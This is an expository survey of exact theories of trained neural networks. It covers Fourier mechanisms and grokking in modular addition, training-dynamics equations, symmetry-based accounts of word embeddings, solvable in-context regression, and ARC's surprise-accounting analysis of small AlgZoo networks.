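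Braun and colleagues had chosen a new name because they suspected that the network might not be doing what theorists call computation in superposition. The objection doesn't make the 100 components wrong, since each input still has its own weights leading into the neurons. But the result is no longer good evidence that the method can separate 100 computations that share 50 neurons. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) still uses this network as a test. When targeted at only three chosen inputs, its method found exactly three mechanisms, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. This is good evidence that the faster method agrees with the full decomposition, whatever the network is computing.

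The features used as an answer key were unreliable because researchers had inferred them from a trained network's task and performance. For the cosine network, algebra shows how every weight affects every output. It doesn't determine whether numbers or waves are the better components, but it shows what each choice leaves unexplained.

Language models have no such derivation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to one and describes good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for identifying the real mechanisms. The decomposition was far from complete even by this necessary standard. When the researchers shrank the supposedly unneeded pieces by random amounts, the model performed only as well as the original had after about 27% of its training.

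## Predicting a training run before it happens

The methods in the previous sections all start from a finished network. Even when Nanda and colleagues traced the wave-based computation back through training, they first had to see which five frequencies the finished network used. A forecast made before the run can use only the settings and, at most, the random starting weights.

The formula lets researchers forecast the size and phase of each wave instead of thousands of separate weights. But many results explain patterns that researchers had already seen, or contain constants fitted to the runs they describe. A match with experiment therefore doesn't always mean that anyone predicted the result.

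### The race inside a neuron

A neuron's random initial weights contain every frequency, but by the end of training one usually dominates. He and colleagues derived equations that show which one it will be.

For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of its wave in the input weights and β its size in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase, so the phase rule holds when D is 0. While all the weights are small,

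dα/dt = 2p · α · β · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D.

He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but their separate equations for the two phases give a plus.

According to the first two equations, a wave grows if its misalignment is below 90° and shrinks if it is above. According to the third, the misalignment falls towards 0, and it falls faster when the output wave is larger. A badly misaligned frequency therefore shrinks or stalls while its phases turn, and then starts to grow.

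The equations for one frequency don't involve any other frequency or neuron. A network with tiny weights gives every answer a probability of about 1/p, so training pushes each neuron to raise the right answers' logits above the average, and this push acts on each frequency separately. The frequencies compete only in that some grow faster than others.

Suppose that two frequencies, A and B, start in the same neuron with all their sizes equal to κ. A is misaligned by 30° and B by 90°. Solving the equations gives these output sizes, as multiples of κ:

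| Time, in units of 1/(pκ) | Size of A | Misalignment of A | Size of B | Misalignment of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30° | 1 | 90° |
| 0.200 | 1.3 | 10° | 1.1 | 39° |
| 0.400 | 2.2 | 1.5° | 1.5 | 10° |
| 0.585 | 10 | 0.01° | 3.0 | 1.1° |
| 0.630 | 100 | below 0.01° | 4.1 | 0.4° |

By the time A has grown tenfold, B is almost perfectly aligned too. B falls behind because it started growing later, and larger waves grow disproportionately faster. If the equations continued to hold, A would become infinite at time 0.635 and B at 0.753. The approximation fails before then, but A is already much larger than B when it does.

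Doubling both of a frequency's starting sizes makes it evolve twice as fast, so B would win if it started about 19% larger than A, despite its worse misalignment.

He and colleagues proved a theorem for frequencies that all start at the same size. Under mild conditions, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate the neuron, with a probability that tends to 1 as p grows. They illustrated this by tracking every frequency in one neuron, and by mapping how large a wave becomes from different starting sizes and misalignments. They already knew that each trained neuron settles on a single frequency, so the theory explains that pattern after the fact. It predicts which frequency will dominate each neuron, and this can be computed from the starting weights before training begins.

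Without the starting weights, the forecast can only be statistical. Random starting weights don't favour any frequency, so each of the 11 frequencies for p = 23 should dominate about 47 of the 512 neurons, give or take six or seven. The chance that any frequency would be missing is negligible, and the trained network did have all 11.

### Where the proof departs from ordinary training

The equations assume a squaring activation, but He and colleagues used ReLU in their main experiments. Training with squaring was often unstable because the few neurons with the best-aligned phases outgrew all the others. The same competition that makes one frequency dominate within a neuron also occurs between neurons, where it is harmful for one to dominate.

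With ReLU, the main frequency still dominated, but small waves appeared at its multiples. In the input weights, these were at three and five times the main frequency. This effect therefore doesn't explain the wave at twice the main frequency that Yip and colleagues found in their transformers' input weights.

The equations also require small weights, because the neurons start to affect one another once the weights are large enough to change the network's probabilities. A lone ReLU neuron can also stay active but memorise a single entry of the addition table, as in one of Memana's counterexamples.

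Finally, the proof assumes that the network trains on every pair of inputs, which rules out grokking because no unseen pairs remain. When He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs, the network first memorised the rest. Each neuron's leading frequency was already visible by then, but other frequencies had grown too. Weight decay then removed those other frequencies, quickly at first and very slowly after about step 10,000.

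This account describes a run that had already happened, but one detail follows from the architecture alone. The network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so it must give a + b and b + a the same answer. With 75% of the pairs in training, a network that has only memorised should therefore get about 72% (0.75 × 22/23) of the unseen pairs right. He and colleagues report that the network got around 70% right and failed on every pair whose mirror image was also unseen.

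*Probability-Signature Dynamics* treats incomplete data more directly. It derives the frequencies that emerge from the statistics of the training examples, without assuming that the network will use waves. In its theory, weight decay acts as a threshold for whether the wave pattern forms.

### Why the largest margin uses every frequency

One can also predict where training should end without following its course. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues does this by showing that, for a given total size of weights, a wide enough squaring network has the largest margin only if it uses every frequency.

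If a network adds up waves of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), with strengths that total 1, the right answer scores 1. Its average lead over the wrong answers is p/(p − 1), however the strength is divided among the frequencies. The margin is the smallest lead, so it can't exceed this average. It equals the average only when all the wrong answers score the same, which requires every frequency to be equally strong. For p = 113, the largest margin is therefore 1.009. The five frequencies in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied would give only 0.48 at equal strengths.

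The theorem depends on how one measures the total size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues cube the length of each neuron's weight vector and add up the results. They assume that the network is trained on every pair, with a very small penalty on this sum. The best possible network then approaches the largest margin.

They tested the prediction by training squaring networks with this unusual penalty. The margin approached the calculated maximum, and the weights had the predicted form. Researchers had already seen single-frequency neurons, but the maximum came from theory, not from a fit to the runs.

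*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the prediction to sums of k numbers modulo p. Its theorem requires 2²ᵏ⁻¹ · (p − 1)/2 neurons. For two numbers, this equals the 4(p − 1) that Morwani and colleagues require. For four numbers modulo 47, the formula gives 2,944, and a trained network of exactly that width used every frequency.

### Why many networks use only a few

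The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on 5 of its 56 frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of frequencies a network uses depends heavily on its architecture. Networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer used all the frequencies. Adding either another hidden layer or a trainable embedding, which gives each number a learned list of values, sharply reduced the count.

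A rough calculation suggests one reason. It assumes that every frequency has the same number of neurons and that the unwanted waves cancel. Multiplying all of a squaring neuron's weights by s multiplies its output by s³. The penalty used by Morwani and colleagues also grows as s³, so it is the same for a given total strength however many frequencies share it. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which grows only as s², so one strong frequency incurs a smaller penalty than several weak ones with the same total strength.

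For p = 113, networks with equal penalties would have these margins:

| Penalty | The five frequencies | All 56 frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of cubed neuron lengths | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Under ordinary weight decay, using the five frequencies is best. But the output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs grows only as s². The weight decay penalty for a given total strength is then the same however the network divides that strength among frequencies, so using every frequency is best again. A trainable embedding adds another layer of weights to the product, which restores the s³ growth and the advantage of using few frequencies.

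This matches the pattern McCracken and colleagues found, but it is an explanation after the fact and doesn't show which few frequencies a network will learn.

### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues do have a prediction for how the number of frequencies should grow with the modulus, which they call n. They assume that each neuron has a single frequency and that the network's m frequencies are a random selection. The logit of each answer is then a sum of m cosines, and the right answer scores m. They proved that the margin exceeds δm with a probability of at least ρ if

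m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For example, with n = 113, δ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 6.2, so seven random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a margin above 1.75. A modulus ten times as large needs only three more frequencies.

A wrong answer scores nearly as high as the right one only if almost all of its cosines are close to 1. Each extra random frequency makes this less likely by a roughly constant factor, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to n, so the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the wrong ones grows with the logarithm of n.

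The theorem shows that a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough, and a simple counting argument rules out using far fewer. With m frequencies, some wrong answer is always at most about n^(−1/m) of a full turn from the right one on every circle, so the margin shrinks towards zero if m stays fixed while n grows.

McCracken and colleagues compare this with the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only one candidate is in both sets. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to use this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of candidates that are near one another on its circle, and the sets overlap at the right answer.

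Tests of the prediction covered multilayer networks and transformers with fixed or learned attention. The moduli spanned several orders of magnitude and included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the frequency counts very closely, and whether the modulus was prime made little difference. Networks with a single frequency appeared occasionally, but only at extreme training settings.

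The forecast of the curve's shape was correct across many architectures. Its height comes from a fit to the trained networks, because the theorem shows how many frequencies are enough for a useful margin but not how many will remain after training.

### The order in which frequencies appear

In the race described by He and colleagues, the starting weights determine which frequency a neuron learns. How the inputs are encoded can also favour some frequencies. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin and colleagues replaced the one-hot list with an arbitrary template of p numbers and represented the number a by shifting the template a places. The network's task was to output the template shifted by a + b.

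Their theory covers squaring networks that start with vanishingly small weights and train on all pairs. It predicts that such a network learns the template's frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest. The loss stays on a plateau while the next group of neurons aligns, then drops when that group becomes active. The height of each plateau depends only on the frequencies the network hasn't yet learned.

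In their example, p was 20 and the template contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. At each plateau, the loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the frequencies not yet learned, divided by 20. The predicted loss therefore plateaus at 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before reaching zero. A network with 18 neurons learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and a simulation of the theory from the same starting weights closely followed its training.

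The theory is less precise about time. It gives only a minimum wait before each drop, inversely proportional to the cube of the frequency's strength. Halving the strength multiplies the minimum wait by eight, if the inactive neurons are equally large in both cases.

For one-hot inputs, every frequency is equally strong, so the template doesn't determine the order in which the model learns them. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) shows that, for a model with complex-valued weights, the starting weights entirely determine this order as they tend to zero. Each new frequency lowers the loss by 1/p of the initial loss. The result again assumes training on all pairs, so it doesn't apply to grokking.

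A more ambitious goal is a formula for the whole loss curve. In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) derived such formulas for a family of models as model size tends to infinity. Their complete solution covers models that learn an identity matrix. Modular addition is closely related to the next case in the family, which involves a three-dimensional table instead of a matrix.

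### Which tasks a network can learn

Some forecasts concern whether training will succeed at all. One is Doshi and colleagues' conjecture that networks can learn any modular polynomial of the form h(g₁(n) + g₂(m)). In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, they tested it by making small changes to polynomials that have this form. Each network had 5,000 neurons and trained on half of the table. All of the original polynomials reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, but the altered ones did not:

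| Original polynomial | Added term | Accuracy modulo 97 | Accuracy modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4n + m²)³ | + nm | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| (2n + 3m)⁴ | − n² | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| (5n³ + 2m⁴)² | − m | 72.3% | 2.6% |

Arithmetic may explain the 72.3%, which otherwise looks like a counterexample to the idea that networks can't learn polynomials without the form. Modulo 97, every non-zero cube has three cube roots. For example, 1, 35 and 61 all have a cube of 1. In the last polynomial, n appears only as n³, so replacing n with another number that has the same cube doesn't change the answer.

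Each unseen pair with a non-zero n therefore has two partners with the same answer. With half of the table in training, there is a 75% chance that the network has seen at least one of them. A network that has memorised the table and learned which values of n are interchangeable would score about 74%. Modulo 23, every number has only one cube root, so this shortcut doesn't exist, and accuracy was 2.6%.

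The conjecture is easy to test because anyone can choose a new polynomial and write down the expected result before training. Doshi and colleagues also proposed a stronger version that covers transformers and other standard architectures. Neither version specifies how much data the network needs, even though no network can reach perfect accuracy from only a few examples.

### How much data a network needs

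In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how much data a network needs to learn addition. Early in training, a wide network's weights may move so little that the network behaves like a fixed set of features with a trainable output layer. Theorists call this the kernel regime.

For a network in this regime, the addition table is no easier to learn than a scrambled one, because the inputs are one-hot and relabelling all the numbers at random gives an equally hard task. Its fixed features would have to suit every possible scrambling at once. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that unless such a network trains on at least a constant fraction of all p² pairs, its expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. They did not prove a corresponding limit on accuracy, because a network can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer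 first.

Once the features can change, much less data is enough. Suppose that a squaring network fits all n of its training pairs with close to the largest possible margin, relative to its largest single weight. Then its error rate on all pairs is at most about

√(p^(5/3)/n),

apart from constants and logarithms. For p = 113, p^(5/3) is about 2,600, or 21% of the table. For p = 1,000 it is 10%. The unknown constants mean that these percentages aren't thresholds for particular networks, but the required share should fall as p grows.

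This theory uses an exact weight solution to show that a suitable network exists. Mohamadi and colleagues built the network from waves, with 8p neurons and no weight larger than 1. They didn't assume that training finds those weights, and they report that gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution in their experience.

In the experiments, the amount of data needed grew as predicted. The networks' features also changed little until the networks had fitted the training pairs, and a great deal afterwards. The theory implies that a network with very small starting weights must leave the kernel regime before it can memorise. This prediction held as well, since shrinking the starting weights eliminated the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, though it also slowed training.

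### Learning while the loss stays flat

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, tested whether a network can start to generalise while its training loss is flat. They trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons to add modulo 31, using 80% of the pairs. From earlier runs, they chose a window from update 4,500 to update 12,000 before drawing the starting weights and training pairs for 20 new runs.

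In all 20 runs, the network classified every training pair correctly throughout the window, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

The features were changing during this time. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that the share of variation in the hidden neurons that depends only on a + b rose from about 2% to 11.5%. Even an ideal squaring network reaches only 40%, because squaring also produces unwanted waves.

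They also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden neurons at regular intervals, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs by update 6,500 in every run, more than 3,000 updates before the network's own did. The hidden neurons therefore contained enough information to generalise before the network's own output layer used it.

This is a real forecast, but it is based on earlier runs rather than a formula for the weights. Two theorems prove that the effect can occur from specially constructed starting weights. One theorem requires more than 500,000 neurons when p is 101. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did not prove that training from random weights reaches a similar state.

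The result also depends on the researchers' unusual optimiser, which takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is. Networks with one hidden layer met a related criterion in 9 of 10 runs for p = 23, 4 of 10 for p = 31, and none for p = 47, 61 or 101. After the researchers adjusted the settings, deeper networks met a looser criterion in 155 of 160 runs at p = 47 and 61. In transformers with one block, the training loss rose while accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100%.

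### When generalisation happens

The theories that come closest to predicting when grokking happens are based on the total size of the weights and make little use of the formula for the weights. After a network has memorised its training data, weight decay gradually shrinks the weights, and the network generalises once they are small enough.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) expresses the delay as proportional to

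(1/γ) · ln(V_mem/V_post),

where V_mem is the squared size of the weights after memorisation, V_post is their squared size after generalisation, and γ is the rate at which they shrink. The delay should therefore be roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. In its runs, the time to generalise multiplied by both settings averaged 9.58. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, that is roughly 9,600 steps.

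The law worked for multiplication as well as addition. Networks that learned multiplication had larger weights after memorising and took about three times as long to generalise. According to the theory, the algebra of the task affects the delay only through the size of the weights. However, V_post is known only once a network has generalised, so a forecast has to use a value from earlier runs.

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) fits two constants at one combination of settings and uses them to predict the delay between memorisation and generalisation in 26 runs with other settings. The delays varied by a factor of 41, and the average error was 17.7%. Repeated runs with identical settings differed by about 20%, so the forecast was about as accurate as the randomness between runs allowed. When the researchers held the size of the weights fixed or turned off weight decay after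 memorisation, none of six networks generalised, while all three unmodified networks did.

An exact law exists only for simpler models. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived one for the late stage of training in linear models, and found that the grokking delay in modular addition scales with the training settings as predicted. But a scaling rule doesn't give the step at which a particular network will generalise. That step also depends on the accuracy threshold used to define generalisation. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) uses the first step at which test accuracy reaches 90%.

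Under ordinary settings (ReLU, training on part of the data, and default starting weights), none of these theories predicts the exact step at which a network begins to generalise from the settings alone. They also don't predict which five frequencies a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied will keep, or the second wave that Yip and colleagues found. The 20% spread between repeated runs limits the accuracy of any timing forecast that ignores the starting weights. The equations of He and colleagues use those weights, but they describe the first stage of training on complete data, long before a network that has memorised part of the table begins to generalise.

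## How far exactness reaches beyond symmetric tasks

The formulas, proofs and forecasts described so far mostly concern highly symmetric tasks. In modular addition, for example, adding 1 to either input adds 1 to the answer, whatever the numbers are. Few tasks are this regular, so it matters how much the exactness depends on symmetry.

### What symmetry buys

In the idealised network with one list of input weights, adding s to both inputs moves every logit 2s places round the circle and changes nothing else. The margin therefore depends only on the difference between the inputs, and swapping them doesn't change it. Checking 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 is enough to cover all 49 sums modulo 7. Modulo 113, 57 checks cover all 12,769 sums, and the idealised network for S₅ needs only one check.

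Symmetry also explains why waves keep appearing. Suppose an operation replaces each of p numbers in a ring with a mixture of itself and its neighbours, using the same proportions everywhere. The operation turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, because shifted copies of a wave add up to a wave of that frequency. Most other patterns change shape. One height and one phase shift per frequency therefore describe the whole operation, which would otherwise take a table of p² weights.

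Only the task and the idealised network have this symmetry exactly. A trained network starts from random weights, which favour some positions by chance, so one check can't replace the others until someone bounds the differences. Other tasks, such as picking the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, don't allow this shortcut even in an idealised network, because 63 is the largest whenever it appears and no shift gives 0 that role.

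### Circles in the calendar

Text can have symmetry too, at least approximately. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from how often words appear near one another. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied embeddings through a table with one entry for each pair of words:

M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

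Here Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would if words were independent. A pair that occurs together twice as often as chance has an entry of 2/3, and a pair that never occurs together has an entry of −2.

For the names of the months, Karkada and colleagues assumed that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, so December and January have the same entry as June and July. This reduces the number of possible different entries from 78 to seven, one for each separation from 0 to 6 months. They proved that each month's embedding coordinates are then cosines and sines of its position in the year, at frequencies 1, 2, 3 and so on. The Fourier transform of the seven entries gives the height of each wave. The frequency-1 pair places the months on a circle in calendar order.

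In Wikipedia, the entries fall off roughly exponentially with separation, so one adjustable number, the rate of decay, determines the whole curve. Suppose that the entry halves with each extra month, adding the contributions from both directions round the year. By the formula, the frequency-1 circle then accounts for 43% of the variation between the months, and frequency 2 for another 22%. The familiar plot of months on a circle would therefore show less than half of the variation, while the theory describes all of it.

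In the same paper, Karkada and colleagues study what happens as the symmetry weakens. Historical years have a first and a last, so shifting them all by ten years pushes some off the end. The embeddings are still waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers, and each must be found by solving an equation numerically. The derivation works only because of special properties of the exponential. US states aren't evenly spaced, and the researchers had no formula for them. They calculated the pattern numerically from the distances between states, and it matched real embeddings only qualitatively.

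The researchers erased every entry of the table that relates one month to another, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings of 25,000 words still put the months on a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which has other meanings.) The table still contains information about the order of the months because words like "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than with others. In a simplified model, the researchers proved that the seasonal pattern strengthens as the number of seasonal words grows, while the number of erased entries stays at 144.

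*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to symmetries other than shifts. Its main result is that if a group's operations leave word statistics unchanged, the embeddings consist of entries from the group's irreducible representations. Irreducible representations also appear in networks trained on S₅. For major and minor chords, where the operations are transposition and inversion, the embeddings produce the circle of fifths from music theory.

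These results are exact for embedding models that can reproduce the whole table, provided the statistics are perfectly symmetric. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes inside large language models empirically, but their theory doesn't cover how such models use context. For example, it doesn't explain why the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

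### Random regression problems

Random data can have the exact symmetry that text has only approximately. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) trained a simplified transformer on prompts that each contain a small regression problem. A prompt lists examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, where every y is the same weighted sum of the entries of its x. The weights w differ from prompt to prompt. The model must work out w from the examples to predict y for a new input, the query. Doing this without further training is called in-context learning.

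The simplification is linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that normally turns attention scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Zhang and colleagues proved that training converges to weights with an exact formula. The trained model's prediction is

query · Γ⁻¹ · (average of yᵢxᵢ over the prompt), with Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N)I.

N is the number of examples in each training prompt, Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs (how much they vary in each direction, and together), and tr Λ is their total variance. If the inputs vary equally in all d directions, with variance 1, Γ is the identity matrix multiplied by 1 + (d + 1)/N, so the symmetry reduces a matrix of weights to one number.

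The formula shows a flaw in the model, which one-dimensional inputs of variance 1 can illustrate. Suppose that each training prompt has N = 20 examples and the true relation is y = 3x. Then Γ is 1.1, and the average of yx in a very long test prompt is 3, so the model predicts a slope of 3/1.1, or 2.73. Only longer training prompts remove this error, because the model has learned to discount averages as if they came from 20 noisy examples, however long the test prompt is.

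The second flaw is worse, because the predicted slope depends on the scale of the inputs. If the test inputs are twice as large, the average of yx rises to 12 and the predicted slope to 10.9, although the true slope is still 3. This happens because the model divides by a constant fixed during training, whereas ordinary least squares would divide by the variance of the inputs in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues proved that the failure persists even after training on prompts with varied input distributions. In their experiments, larger transformers with softmax and other nonlinear parts handled such shifts better, so those models must do something that the formula doesn't capture.

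The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, a particular kind of starting weights and an unlimited supply of training prompts. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, dropped the last assumption. They fixed one of the model's matrices, which makes the prediction a linear function of the remaining weights. If σ is the list of those weights, training follows

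dσ/dt = −Aσ + b,

where A and b depend only on the training examples and the weight decay. Each independent direction in σ approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate given by an eigenvalue of A. Training and test error at every moment follow from this, for one particular dataset and one set of starting weights. Nobody can yet make such a forecast for the networks that grok modular addition. But it isn't a short formula, since inputs with 20 entries already require the eigenvalues of a 420 by 420 matrix.

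*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that softmax attention, the kind used in real models, behaves like linear attention when prompts are long enough, and that training it on linear regression then brings its error arbitrarily close to the best achievable. For nonlinear tasks, *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) shows that linear attention, the solvable model, can learn only the linear part of the relation. For example, y = (w · x)² has no linear part when the inputs are normally distributed, because the average of yx is zero, so the model learns nothing about w.

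### A formula as large as the data

Ordinary word statistics have no overall symmetry, yet a closed form for the embeddings still exists. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, derived one for a close relative of word2vec, a widely used embedding algorithm. They replaced word2vec's loss with a fourth-degree polynomial that matches it when the embeddings are small, and weighted the word pairs so that every entry of the table M counts equally. The loss then becomes

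(g/4) · ‖WWᵀ − M‖² + constant,

where g is a constant and row i of W is the embedding of word i. The best embeddings with d dimensions are the d leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Only a rotation of the whole space remains undetermined.

Training has an exact description too, if the weights start very small and follow the average loss in tiny steps. Each eigenvector grows along an S-shaped curve and is halfway to its final strength at about

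t = (1/λ) · ln(λ/s²),

where λ is its eigenvalue and s² its starting strength. With s² = 0.0001, an eigenvalue of 4 gets halfway at time 2.6 and an eigenvalue of 2 at time 5.0, so the model learns the directions one after another. For random starting weights, the derivation drops terms that should become negligible, and the researchers left a rigorous proof of that step to later work.

They tested whether the altered problem still resembles word2vec by training both on two billion words from Wikipedia, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200-dimensional embeddings. They compared the two on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "king" as "woman" does to "man".

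| Embeddings | Correct analogies |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Solvable version, trained | 65.1% |
| Solvable version, calculated from M without training | 66.3% |
| Older formula, log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) with negative values set to 0 | 50.6% |
| Older formula, log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) | 8.4% |

The older formulas take the exact solution for unlimited dimensions and cut it down to 200. It worked much better to include the 200-dimension limit from the start and exactly solve a slightly inaccurate version of the problem.

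This result is exact in a different sense from the cosine formula. It explains where the embeddings come from but doesn't simplify them, because for a vocabulary of 10,000 it derives their two million numbers from about 50 million distinct entries in M. The first three eigenvectors correspond to recognisable topics (biography, government and geography), but the words closest to the hundredth include "doctor", "bar", "disc" and "oregon". The formula is equally exact for both. Symmetry reduced the calendar's 78 distinct entries to seven, but nothing does the same for the vocabulary as a whole.

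### Small networks without a formula

*AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. These networks have neither strong symmetry nor a formula derived from data. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less understand has 32 parameters.

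They have spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The numbers can be any real numbers, drawn at random from a normal distribution, so brute force isn't available. The network reads the numbers x one at a time and updates a list h of hidden neurons after each:

new h = ReLU(A · h + B · x).

After the last number, an output matrix turns h into one logit per position. With d neurons and sequences of length n, the model has d² + d + nd weights.

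The smallest network that the researchers describe in detail has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, so it only has to identify the smaller one. ARC gives an exact weight solution in which one neuron ends at ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and the other at ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The logit for position 2 minus the logit for position 1 is 2(x₁ − x₂), which is positive exactly when the second number is smaller. For inputs 0.7 and 0.2, the neurons end at 0 and 0.5, and the logits are −0.5 and 0.5.

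The trained network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 sequences. Since each ReLU is either on or off, the difference between the network's two logits is linear within each of six input regions. In four of these regions, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the answer would always be right if two coefficients were exactly equal, but in the trained network they are equal only to within about one part in 2,048. This mismatch tilts the boundary between the two answers, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 12,900, close to the measured rate.

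### Surprise accounting

This calculation illustrates what ARC means by an explanation, which is a mechanistic estimate of a network's loss or, in these examples, its accuracy. A mechanistic estimate comes from the network's structure instead of from test runs. It can be very crude. For example, one could estimate the accuracy of a network that chooses among ten positions as 10% before looking at its weights.

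ARC measures how much an explanation leaves unexplained by counting bits of surprise. A yes-or-no check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit. Guessing a sum modulo 23 has a 1 in 23 chance of being right, so a network that gets all 529 sums right has about 2,400 bits of surprise if there is no explanation. An explanation can lower this total, but any surprising facts about the weights that it relies on also count toward it.

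For the ten-weight network, the account goes as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Two pairs of coefficients equal to within one part in 2¹¹ | 22 |
| Accuracy, given all of the above | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC defines full understanding as a total no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Training probably had to make the two pairs of coefficients nearly equal, so a total of 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. The definition's weakness is that nobody knows precisely how many bits training used, and the number needed to store the weights gives only an upper limit.

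The standard rules out some correct explanations. Checking every linear region works for a network with six regions, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with sequence length, and every check adds surprise, so a complete list of checks for a larger network would be correct but would not count as understanding under this standard.

The network with four neurons and three numbers has 32 weights and an accuracy of 98.5%. Even at this size, the researchers needed approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the number of regions. Their two estimates of its accuracy use different amounts of computation and roughly match the efficiency of random sampling. They also built a network of this kind by hand that is right 99.99% of the time, but they are less sure that they fully understand the trained one.

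### Five neurons out of sixteen

The network that resisted has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and has 432 weights. Its accuracy is 95.3%. After rescaling, ARC's researchers found a pair of neurons that hardly depend on the other 14 and that together track the largest number so far. At each step,

- neuron 2 becomes the sum of neurons 2 and 4, which is the previous maximum (or 0 if no number has been positive)
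- neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − previous maximum), which is how much the new number raises it.

For the sequence 0.3, 1.2, 0.9, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 0.3 and 1.2, and neuron 4 takes the values 0.3, 0.9 and 0.

Three more neurons use this pair to calculate maxima with and without a particular number. After 0.9 arrives, neuron 7 holds the maximum of all three numbers minus 0.9, which is 0.3. Neuron 6 holds the maximum without the middle number, minus 0.9, which is 0. Leaving out the middle number lowers the maximum, so the middle number is the largest and the maximum of the rest is the second largest. Neuron 1 does the same for the number before the middle one in a longer sequence.

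Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that calculates all ten such maxima and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has only 16. Most of the other 11 trained neurons have dense connections that don't match anything in the handmade network. The approximations for the five understood neurons also leave errors, which matter more for the more complicated neurons. ARC therefore has a working algorithm for the task and a description of part of the network, but no good estimate of the network's accuracy.

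In response to the challenge, one commenter closely fitted four of the neurons with a linear function of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the accuracy, while setting all but the two largest numbers to zero raised it to 100%, so the mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. This reader also noticed that the pattern of active neurons is fairly stable after a large number arrives. Once that pattern is known, the remaining steps combine into a single matrix, which is much easier to study.

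These findings came largely from watching the network run. To count as an explanation in ARC's sense, they would have to follow from the weights and give a figure for the network's accuracy.

### Competing with random samples

ARC also compares its estimates with the simplest alternative, which is to run the network on random inputs and count the mistakes. In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that some method of mechanistic estimation, given suitable advice about the network, has an average squared error no higher than sampling's for any amount of computation.

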